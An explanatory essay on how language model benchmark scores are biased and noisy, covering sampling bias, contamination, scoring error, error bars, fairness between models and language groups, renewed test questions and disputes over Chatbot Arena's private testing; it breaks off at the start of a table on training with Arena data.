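# Sampling bias and fairness in fixed language model benchmarks, and tests whose questions are renewed

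## What a benchmark score estimates

A benchmark is a standard test for language models, the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It consists of items, each of which is a question or task with a rule for deciding whether an answer earns the point. In GSM8K, a widely used test of grade-school mathematics, each item is a short word problem, and the model gets the point when its final answer exactly matches the stored one. A model's accuracy is the share of items it gets right, and a leaderboard ranks models by accuracy or a similar score. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and buyers and policymakers read them as evidence of what it can do.

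Few of these readers care about the items themselves. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users want to know whether a system can do mathematics, since that decides whether it can file their taxes or teach their children. The items stand in for a much larger set that nobody could write out in full. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes the items of any test as in effect a sample from that set. The larger set is the target population, which contains all the items the score is meant to represent, each weighted by how much its kind matters. A score is therefore an estimate of performance on the target population, much like the result of an opinion poll.

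Most benchmarks use their questions to estimate performance on a wider set of questions, but in some tests the questions themselves are the target. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) mentions driving-theory tests whose questions are public, and famous open problems, where a single success is the goal.

### The score as a sum

Take one model and one item q. Let p(q) be the chance that the model answers q correctly, supposing that it has never met the item before and that the marking is sound. The average of p(q) over the target population, with its weights, is the figure a reader wants. Call it μ. The test yields a score S, which differs from μ by four terms:

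S = μ + b + e + c + ε

Sampling bias, b, depends on the pool of material that test writers draw on, such as exam papers, a website or their own ideas. It equals the average of p(q) over that pool minus μ. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with. If the target population includes problems with awkward numbers, b is positive.

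Inflation from exposure, e, arises when a model has trained on the items, their answers or close copies of either (contamination, covered in a later section). Let p*(q) be the model's chance of answering item q correctly after any such exposure. Then e is the average of p*(q) − p(q), which is zero for a model that has seen none of this material.

Scoring error, c, arises when wrong answer keys, faulty judges or confusing format instructions make the recorded points differ from the correct answers. If r(q) is the chance that the model receives the point, c is the average of r(q) − p*(q), which can be negative. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, estimated that about 5% of GSM8K items are wrong or ambiguous. To find some of them, they had Llama 3.1 70B answer every question 50 times, then read by hand 18 items on which it was almost never right but gave fairly consistent answers.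 They judged 44.4% of these to be mislabelled or ambiguous. At the 5% rate, a model that solved every problem would lose about 5 points because of the key. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 95.3%, so its shortfall from 100% may be due as much to the key as to the model.

Scoring error can be larger when another language model does the marking. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied AILuminate, a test of whether models give unsafe answers, using a panel of three judge models. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average score, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%.

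The rest is random noise, ε, which is the difference between S and the average of r(q) over the whole pool. It comes from which items the builders happened to draw and which answers the model happened to give, and it averages to zero over many repetitions.

A single score does not show how large any of these terms is. They can also cancel, so a model that gained 5 points from exposure and lost 5 to a bad answer key would score exactly μ.

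### How large the noise is

Noise is the one term that a simple formula can size from the results alone. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as independent random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. When each item scores 0 or 1 and there are n of them, the standard error, which is the typical size of ε, is

SE = √( S(1 − S) / n )

SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming tasks from real software projects, has 500 items. If a model scores 80% on it, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.0179, or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 3.5 points, on either side of the score, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

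Now suppose a second model scores 84% on the same 500 items, a lead of 4 points. Models of similar ability tend to get the same questions wrong, so comparing the two item by item removes the variation they share. Wang's rule of thumb, based on measurements of many thousands of pairs of models, is that the standard error of the difference is usually about that of a single score. The margin on the difference is then about 3.5 points, which is smaller than the lead. Treating the two results as separate experiments would give a margin of about 4.8 points, and the lead could be luck.

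Part of the noise comes from the model's answers, because the same model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. On MuSR, a reasoning test with 756 items, Zhang and colleagues found gaps of 5.4 to 8.6 points between the best and worst single runs of the same model. Asking each question k times and averaging helps, up to a point:

SE² = (variance between items) / n + (variance between answers to one item) / (n × k)

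Raising k, the number of answers sampled per question, reduces only the variance that comes from the answers. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so the variance is 1/12 from the choice of questions and 1/6 from the answers. Even unlimited resampling would therefore remove at most two thirds of the total variance.

The simple formula can also underestimate the standard error. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller calculated a standard error for DROP of 1.34 points after accounting for this, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula.

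How much of this noise the error bar should include depends on what the score is meant to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those. The study evaluated 22 leading models on three benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, shows that the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, because they allow for the choice of items, and that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

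Generalized accuracy is still not μ, because it is accuracy on questions similar to those in the benchmark. Those questions amount to the builders' pool, which may differ from the target population. Estimating generalized accuracy more carefully therefore does not remove sampling bias. Exposure causes a different problem, because the statistical methods rely on the published items being typical of the unpublished ones, which is false for a model that has trained on the published items.

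### What more items cannot repair

Because n stands under the square root, four times as many items halve the noise. The other terms contain no n at all. Suppose that μ is 75%, that b, e and c together add 5 points, and that the score comes out at exactly 80%:

| Items | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | Contains the true 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 72.2% to 87.8% | yes |
| 500 | 1.8 | 76.5% to 83.5% | no |
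| 2,000 | 0.9 | 78.2% to 81.8% | no |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 79.2% to 80.8% | no |

The small test's interval is wide enough to include the true score. The large test's estimate is just as wrong, but its narrower interval excludes the true score and makes the estimate look far more precise.

Survey researchers call this the big data paradox. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of how many Indian adults had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose in mid-2021, and checks both against the official vaccination record. The larger survey had a median sample of 25,000 people and an average error of 37%, while the smaller one, with a designed sample of 2,700 people, had an average error of 14%.

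Adding items also doesn't remove the error that comes from the conditions of a test. Messing's simulations left the choice of prompt and judge out of the error bars, as is common practice, and the 95% intervals contained the right value less often as items were added. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied tests of agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks through surrounding software called a scaffold. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably these tests rank the underlying models. Even infinitely many tasks of the same kind would add at most 0.097 to that reliability, because some models do better with one scaffold and some with another, and most of the tests had tried only two or three scaffolds. They also note that generalising to new tasks of the benchmark's own kind does not establish that the benchmark represents real-world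 uses, which is again the problem of b.

### Fairness between models

Readers of a leaderboard often want only the ranking. If b, e and c were the same for every model, they would cancel out in any comparison, and the ranking would be correct despite the error in every score. A benchmark is fair between models if no model gains or loses from how the builders chose the items, from exposure to them or from access to the test. This condition fails when b, e or c differs between models.

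In an invented example, four models take an old public test of 500 items, then a new test of 500 unseen items on the same subject.

| Model | Old test | New test | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 74% | −14 |
| B | 84% | 66% | −18 |
| C | 79% | 69% | −10 |
| D | 70% | 58% | −12 |

A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests rank the same models, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models that the tests put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs, and the tests agree on five and disagree on one (B and C), so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of models and d is each model's change in rank. Here B and C each move one place, so rho is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. If the only difference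 between the tests were that A fell from first place to last, tau would be 0 and rho would be −0.2.

Neither coefficient reflects the drop of at least 10 points in every model's score. Two tests can have a rank correlation of 1 even if one of them greatly overstates every score. A changed order does not prove unfairness either. C's lead of 3 points on the new test is within the noise, even by Wang's rule of thumb. The swing from 5 points behind B to 3 points ahead is harder to attribute to chance. B may have gained more than C from exposure to the old items, or the new items may happen to suit C.

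### Fairness between groups, and validity

A test is fair between groups if it represents the languages, cultures and people that the model will serve. Suppose three quarters of a test's items are in English and one quarter in Bengali, and a model gets 90% of the English items right and 50% of the Bengali ones. Its score is 80%. If half its users write in Bengali, μ is 70% and the sampling bias is 10 points. If every model on the leaderboard showed the same pattern, the ranking would be fair between models, but a Bengali speaker who relied on the 80% would still greatly overestimate how well the model works in Bengali.

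All of this assumes that someone has already decided which items belong in the target population for "reasoning" or "safety". Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers had to justify tests of things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. A test can give consistent scores without being valid. *Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, describes a coding benchmark whose rankings barely change from run to run. Its items come from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are the ones that trained on that site, so the benchmark is measuring memory.

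One way to check what a benchmark measures is to see which other benchmarks rank models similarly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and computed Spearman's rho for every pair. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias, but ranking the models by BBQ accuracy gave an order closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. This makes it risky to treat high BBQ accuracy as evidence that a model is unbiased. It does not settle what BBQ measures, because the other bias tests may be poor or may use a different definition of bias.

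### Fixed and renewed tests

A static benchmark keeps the same items from one model to the next, which makes scores easy to compare but means that exposure to the items can build up over time. A dynamic benchmark replaces, regenerates or redraws its items over time or for each run. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents a static benchmark as a dataset D of questions, expected answers and a scoring function. A dynamic benchmark adds a transformation T, which produces a new dataset D_t = T_t(D) at each time t. D may be empty, in which case T creates the items from scratch.

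Builders renew items in five main ways:

- They take questions from recent sources, such as competitions held after a model's training data end.
- They keep a private bank and draw a new test from it each time, as Zhang, Shen and colleagues, in *LLMEval-Fair*, do with 220,000 graduate-level questions.
- They write templates or rules and let a program fill in new names and numbers.
- They ask people to write questions that current models get wrong.
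- They have a language model rewrite old questions or compose new ones.

Renewal can also fail, and Chen and colleagues propose six criteria for judging a dynamic benchmark. In the formulas below, N( ) is the number of items, and D_i and D_j are two renewed versions of D.

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Correctness | How well the new answer key agrees, on average, with the true answers, as supplied for instance by an expert |
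| Scalability | New items per original item and unit of cost: N(T(D)) / (N(D) × cost) |
| Collision | Overlap between two versions: N(D_i ∩ D_j) / N(D); also the number of versions it takes before every item of an earlier one has reappeared |
| Stability of complexity | The variance in difficulty from one version to the next |
| Diversity | How much the new items differ from the originals, and the versions from each other |
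| Interpretability | Whether a person can follow how the items came about, which makes errors cheaper to find (no formula) |

They found that existing dynamic benchmarks do not fully meet these criteria. Stability of complexity may be the hardest to check, since there is no general measure of difficulty. Without one, a lower score on new items could mean either that exposure had inflated the old score or that the new items are harder. Comparing versions then requires linking, which puts them on one scale.

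Most of the criteria relate to a term of the sum. Low collision limits e, correctness limits c, and a scalable method supplies enough items to keep ε small. None of the six compares the items with the target population. Diversity comes closest, but it measures only whether versions differ from the original and from one another. A program that generated endless correct, varied and equally hard puzzles about train timetables could do well on all six criteria, but its b as a test of mathematical reasoning might be as large as that of any fixed test.

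## How test questions are selected and what the selection misses

Sampling bias enters a benchmark when its builders choose the questions. They define the ability they want to test, find a source of questions, filter out the ones that look faulty or uninformative, and decide how many to keep on each topic. Any of these steps can move a score away from μ, the model's accuracy on the target population.

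The review by Bean and colleagues provides the fullest evidence on how builders take these steps. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by the language model GPT-4o mini left 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The review's percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also does not cover tests that companies release without peer review.

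### Defining the ability

Sampling bias has no definite size until a benchmark's builder defines the ability being tested, because that definition determines which questions belong in the target population. If one builder defines medical ability as passing a licensing exam and another as answering patients' questions, the same score could be nearly unbiased under the first definition and heavily biased under the second.

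Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% define what they measure, but the reviewers judged about half of these definitions to be contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Most of the benchmarks (61.2%) describe an ability with several parts. For example, one article on agents includes recognising what the user wants and producing structured output in "agentic capabilities". If the questions leave out a part, the score doesn't measure it, however many questions there are.

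A vague definition also makes bad results hard to interpret, as when BBQ and other tests of social bias give conflicting results. Desai and colleagues therefore ask developers to document the concept they are measuring, including its scope and boundaries, before anyone judges validity.

### Finding a source

Of the benchmarks in the review, 43.3% used new questions written by hand, 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks, 38.2% took questions from exams and other existing material, and 31.2% used questions written by language models. The shares add up to more than 100% because many benchmarks combine sources. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a request in plain English.

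A benchmark that reuses questions is also shaped by how they were originally selected. For example, AIME problems are designed to be solved without a calculator, so a benchmark that reuses them inherits that limit on arithmetic, whether or not its builders considered it.

Bean and colleagues also recorded how builders picked items from the available material:

| Method | How it works | Used at all | Used alone |
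|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Take data that are easy to obtain | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Targeted | Map out the range of tasks and choose items deliberately within it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | Keep every item that meets stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random | Define the range of tasks and draw from it by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The article gives two figures for the share of benchmarks that used convenience sampling. In its results section, 12.3% used it alone and "another 27.0%" used it in part, which makes 39.3%. In its recommendations, the total is 27.0%. The article's other percentages suggest that 39.3% is correct. Benchmarks that used a single method add up to 47.6%, so if the four methods cover every benchmark, the other 52.4% combined at least two. Each of those counts toward the partial share of at least two methods, so the partial shares must total at least 104.8%. They total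 110.2% if 27.0% used convenience sampling in part, but only 97.9% if 27.0% is the total for convenience sampling.

Random sampling guards against bias only within the list that the builder draws from, so a random draw from a tutorial website represents only that website. Unlike the other methods, though, it can give every item in the list a known chance of selection above zero. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) recommends this kind of sample, called a probability sample, because the evaluator can then correct for unequal chances.

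To show what happens when a sample isn't drawn fairly, researchers used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated every response from a model. They drew samples in which responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the rest, then estimated average satisfaction as if the draw had been fair. The big data paradox appeared again. The error persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time. A company that tests a chatbot on its own traffic can easily have the same problem, because complaints and automatic flags often determine which conversations a human grader sees.

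### Filtering the items

Most question pools contain some questions with ambiguous wording or wrong answers, and builders have good reason to remove them. Checking every question by hand is expensive, so some builders use models' answers to find questions that may be faulty. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 20 answers to every question from each of six Qwen3 models of increasing ability. They flagged a question when stronger models did worse on it than weaker ones by more than chance would readily explain. The method flagged 56.25% of the items they analysed in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 31.80% of those in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but only 8.87% in GSM8K.

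Inspection of flagged items found real faults in content and scoring, but a flag is only a reason to check an item. The share of GSM8K items flagged fell to 3.79% with the older Qwen2.5 models and rose to 28.13% with a mixture of model families. Deleting every flagged item would therefore make the test's contents depend on which models were used.

Builders may also drop sound questions that fail to separate the models, which changes what the score means. Suppose that every current model solves half of the target population, no model solves another 10%, and results differ on the remaining 40%. Two models solve 60% and 40% of that last group, so their true scores are 74% and 66%. A test made only of the questions that separate them would show 60% and 40%. The order is right, but both scores are too low and a gap of 8 points has become 20. (Adversarial selection, which keeps questions because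 particular models get them wrong, has problems of its own that a later section covers.)

Test makers can also use earlier models' results to shorten a test, keeping only the questions that best predict those models' full scores. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which no such method consistently beat a random subset when the new model was more accurate than the earlier ones. This is usually the case when a test must measure progress.

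### Fixing the mix of topics

A test can rank the wrong model first even if every question is sound, because its mix of question types may differ from the mix in real use. For example, a test might be 90% type A and 10% type B, while real use is half and half.

| Model | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Test score | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 50% | 86.0% | 70.0% |
| Y | 80% | 75% | 79.5% | 77.5% |

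X scores 6.5 points higher than Y on the test but 7.5 points lower in use. The sampling bias b is 16 points for X and 2 points for Y, so the test is also unfair between models. ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions dominated by biology, can have a similar problem. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) points out that a model that has mastered biology can score higher than one with a better grasp of science as a whole.

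The mix of topics in a test can change how models rank. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers drew 1,000-question tests from one large collection, 100 under each of four schemes: at random, balanced by subject, and with the topic proportions of two existing evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. When they compared each model's ranks under every pair of schemes, the ranks differed significantly in 53.3% of the comparisons in English and 54.4% in Korean.

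The choice of questions is most likely to change the ranking of models with nearly equal scores. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) examines pairs of models within one percentage point of each other. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it favours one group of test-takers over another of the same overall ability; here, the groups are model families. Rescoring the models on the half of the questions with the least DIF reversed the order of between 30.9% and 47.1% of the close pairs on four benchmarks. Halving a test adds noise that would reverse some pairs anyway, but the reversal rates were 16.9 to 28.6 percentage points higher than with random halves of similar composition.

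The same problem arises when a leaderboard averages several benchmarks. *BenchScope* (2026) tested 10,000 random sets of weights on one such average of six benchmarks. The top model changed in 38% of the trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. Choosing equal weights is also a decision about the target population, although the people who run leaderboards rarely defend it as one.

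When a test draws its questions from several sources, a reader can trust a wide gap between models more than a narrow one, and either gap more than the scores themselves. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests whether models can judge how urgently a patient needs care, using cases from several sources. Leaving out one source at a time changed individual scores by up to 13.5 points and rankings by up to five places, but the best and worst models kept their positions.

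### Reweighting the score

When a test reports accuracy for each type of question, a reader can correct the overall score for an unrepresentative mix of types without running the models again. If w_k is the share of type k in real use and S_k is the model's accuracy on it, the corrected score is the sum of w_k × S_k over all types. For X this is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70, and for Y it is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 75 = 77.5, so Y correctly ranks above X. Survey researchers call this post-stratification. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses it because attempts to rewrite prompts in new styles succeeded more often for some levels of difficulty than for others, so the rewritten test could contain too many easy questions. The correction gives each level the share it had in the original test.

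The repair makes the score less precise. If the test in the example has 500 items, only 50 are of type B, and each must now count nine times as much as a type A item. The standard error of X's score rises from about 1.5 points to 3.6. With 250 items of each type it would have been 1.8, so a builder who knows the proportions in advance would get a more precise score by sampling in those proportions.

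Statistical models can stretch a small number of items further. Kawano and colleagues combine a type's own result with a prediction based on the other types:

estimate = γ × own result + (1 − γ) × prediction, where γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here d is the variance of the type's own result, and σ² is the variance of the true accuracies around the predictions. If 25 items give a standard error of 10 points and the true accuracies typically lie 10 points from the predictions, γ is one half. On two datasets where every outcome was known, this method's estimates were closer to the true values than estimates from each type's own items alone. The method can still mislead about a type that is unlike the rest, because it pulls that type's estimate towards theirs.

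Weighting cannot make up for a type with no items. Suppose type C makes up 20% of use, A and B make up 40% each, and the test contains no C. Y then earns 62 points from A and B, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from 62% to 82%, depending on its accuracy on C. X's could be anywhere from 56% to 76%. The ranges overlap, so the test cannot rank the two without an assumption about C.

A buyer can sometimes choose between models without knowing the exact weights. X beats Y by 10 points on type A questions and loses by 25 on type B, so they tie when type A makes up 25/35 of use, or about 71%. A buyer who is sure that the share is well below that can choose Y. Reweighting also assumes that the type B questions on the test resemble those in use. If they came from an easier source, the corrected score keeps that bias, and the bias can't be detected from the results.

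### Questions that share a passage or a source

Questions about one passage, like those in DROP, reveal less about a model than the same number of unrelated questions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, recalls a formula from survey research for the size of the loss, called the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average number of questions per passage, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on questions about the same passage. For 500 questions on 100 passages, with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The variance is therefore three times what the simple formula gives, and the test is about as informative as 167 unrelated questions. At a score of 80%, the standard error rises from 1.8 points to 3.1. The two standard errors that Miller calculated for DROP imply a design effect of about 9.

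Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which treats passages as the independent draws. GYROval cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters (here, passages), below which the correction tends to underestimate the error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the standard formulas, with or without clustering, on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

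Questions can overlap without sharing a passage. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) groups questions on which models show similar patterns of success and failure. Counting each group once, or weighting questions by their similarity, moved some models up to five places in the ranking.

The hardest case is a test whose questions all come from one source, which was true of 33.6% of the reviewed benchmarks. If every question comes from a single exam board, we cannot tell from the results how much the scores would change with another board's questions. The error bars therefore leave out that variation, and it becomes part of b.

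### Answers that go out of date

A question's stored answer can become wrong after the question is selected. SelfAware, a test released in 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India is marked wrong. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for such cases in five tests of factual knowledge. They used a language model to pick out questions whose answers can change, searched the web for the answers current in July 2025, and compared these with the stored ones. The last column here is the product of the two shares they report.

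| Benchmark | Released | Questions whose answers can change | Outdated share of those | Outdated share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

These figures are probably too high. When annotators checked 105 of the search results, about 10% were wrong, and a wrong search result can make a good answer key look outdated. BoolQ's 63.8% is especially doubtful, because its questions have yes-or-no answers and random guesses would disagree with the key only about half the time. BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question. If the test is meant to measure reading, an answer that follows the passage is correct even if the facts have since changed.

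Outdated answer keys affect some models' scores more than others. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for giving a current answer on 23.1% of the changeable questions, compared with 10.6% for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. This lowers their scores on the whole test by about 4.5 and 2.1 points, so the more up-to-date model loses more. Models that repeat the old answer are marked correct. In the sum for a score, this is scoring error, c. A builder can avoid it by leaving out every question whose answer might change, but then the test wouldn't measure how well a model keeps up with events, and b would replace c.

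### Test tasks and real use

Several recent studies compare the contents of benchmarks with what people do at work or ask of chatbots. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, examined 43 agent benchmarks. They used GPT-5 to match a sample of the tasks to O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and the activities they involve. Human annotators checked 90 of the tasks and agreed with about 90% of the matches.

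The tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment, and most of these involve programming. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, accounts for 1.4% of the tasks, and legal work, where 70% is digital, accounts for 0.3%. A test with more tasks doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of work. WebShop, a test of online shopping, has 12,251 tasks and covers 8.7% of the domains of work, while GDPval covers 47.8% with 220 tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", since builders favour work that is easy to describe in writing and easy to check.

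Employment is only one way to weight a test's questions. It counts much physical labour that no chatbot performs, and programming may deserve more than 7.6% of the questions because software supports work in other fields. *JobBench* (2026) criticises tests such as GDPval for choosing tasks mainly by economic value, and builds on a survey of which tasks workers would like to hand over. Weighting by employment, by pay or by workers' wishes gives different target populations, so a test could represent one of them well and another badly.

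*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) builds its test from a population of work tasks. The paper starts with the 18,796 task descriptions in O\*NET, narrows them to 2,131 from 287 occupations that involve computers, identifies the skills these share, and creates test tasks for each skill. This targeted sampling lets a reader see what the test leaves out.

Knowledge tests are similarly mismatched with what users ask. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compares climate benchmarks with questions people ask chatbots and each other online. The benchmarks focus on science and looking up facts, while users more often want practical knowledge and clearly structured explanations. The users' questions came from Reddit and public collections such as WildChat. These are also convenience samples, but the patterns were similar across them.

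A mismatch in content shows that a score could be biased, but not by how much. If models did equally well on legal work and programming, a test made entirely of programming questions would give the right score for both. Measuring the bias requires results from real use, which few benchmarks have. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes in a company, is an exception. It compared its ranking of 12 models with the accuracy of their forecasts about changes that real companies had made. The rank correlation was 0.92, and the benchmark ranked the better forecaster higher in 89% of pairs. However, the evidence is thin. The 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.92, and leaving out two changes at US banks lowers the correlation to 0.73.

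### Narrow tests and narrow claims

Test builders can reasonably reply to much of this criticism that a test of school mathematics does not have to represent all of reasoning if nobody claims that it does. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) supports this view by treating validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. On this account, researchers should state the conclusion, list the conditions under which it would follow, gather evidence for and against them, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Bean and colleagues apply similar reasoning to GSM8K. They call it generally valid for grade-school mathematics questions but ask for more clarity when people read its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

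Most builders keep to their own definitions. The reviewers judged the claims consistent with the definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) also conclude in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that benchmark scores remain useful evidence if readers interpret them with care.

A narrow claim still needs a good sample of its narrow population. Questions from one textbook may represent that textbook better than they represent school mathematics. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues describe representativeness as a trade-off between completeness and cost, in which benchmark builders must decide which kinds of generalisation to test and which to assume. The paper suggests testing changes that people mostly handle well but models often don't, such as adding digits to the numbers in a problem.

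Narrowing the claim also doesn't show which model a buyer should choose. "X scores 86% on a test that is nine tenths type A" is valid, but a buyer whose work is half type B should still choose Y.

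## Unequal treatment of models and of language communities

A test with a perfect mix of questions can still favour one model over another, because of when the developers trained the models or how much access they had to the test. Suppose a benchmark appears in 2024. A model whose training data end in 2023 can't have seen the questions, but a rival from 2025 may have trained on them and gained points that way. (The next section explains how test questions get into training data.)

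Asking new questions should remove this advantage, and Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, gets new ones all the time because its visitors write them. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a positive strength π_i and assumes that

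P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The published score is a rescaled logarithm of this strength. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes that aren't ties, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined whether the site treats developers equally. They combined records of 2 million of these contests with leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 developers, and found unequal use of private testing and unequal access to data. The site's operators dispute much of the paper's conclusions. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the site, and they disclose this.

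### Choosing the best of many private variants

Developers can test unreleased models on the site under code names. To find out which developers were doing so, Singh and colleagues collected 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google, and none to academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its maker, and Meta's may be unusually high because the company was about to release Llama 4.

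The developers did not have to publish every variant's score, so they could publish only the best one. This raises the expected score even if all the variants are equally good. If measured scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 averages 1.54σ above the mean, and the best of 27 about 2σ above it. With a σ of 10 points, a developer that tests 27 variants can therefore expect a top score about 20 points higher than a developer that tests one.

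The size of the advantage depends on σ, and the paper's figures for the advantage are inconsistent. Its summary of a simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

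Arena's reply is convincing for the part of σ that comes from luck, since a lucky variant's score should fall as more people vote. But variants can also differ in how much voters like them, and new votes won't remove that difference. Arena considers testing several variants a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. It still gives them an advantage over a developer that submits only one model, and the variant that voters prefer may not be the best at other work.

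Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them. Arena objected, correctly, that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. But a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from that noise.

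Arena also denied favoring anyone. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested privately before their experiments. Even if the same rule applied to everyone, developers with many models to test gained more from it.

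*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that Arena publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena instead planned to label a model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. This would correct scores that were high by luck, but would still let a developer choose the variant that voters like best.

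### Unequal access to prompts and votes

A developer that runs its own model for the site also sees the prompts that visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. On their busiest days, individual models from these companies took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for the smaller developer Reka. Arena said it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

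Singh and colleagues and Arena give similar figures for open models when both count the same kinds of model. Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at 8.9% of the data, and Arena countered that open models make up 40.9%. Arena's figure includes models such as Llama, whose developers release the trained model but not everything used to make it. Singh and colleagues counted these separately, at 29.7%, so their total for open models is 38.6%.

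To see whether the data help, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model on different amounts of Arena data. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Arena data in the training mix | Wins on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
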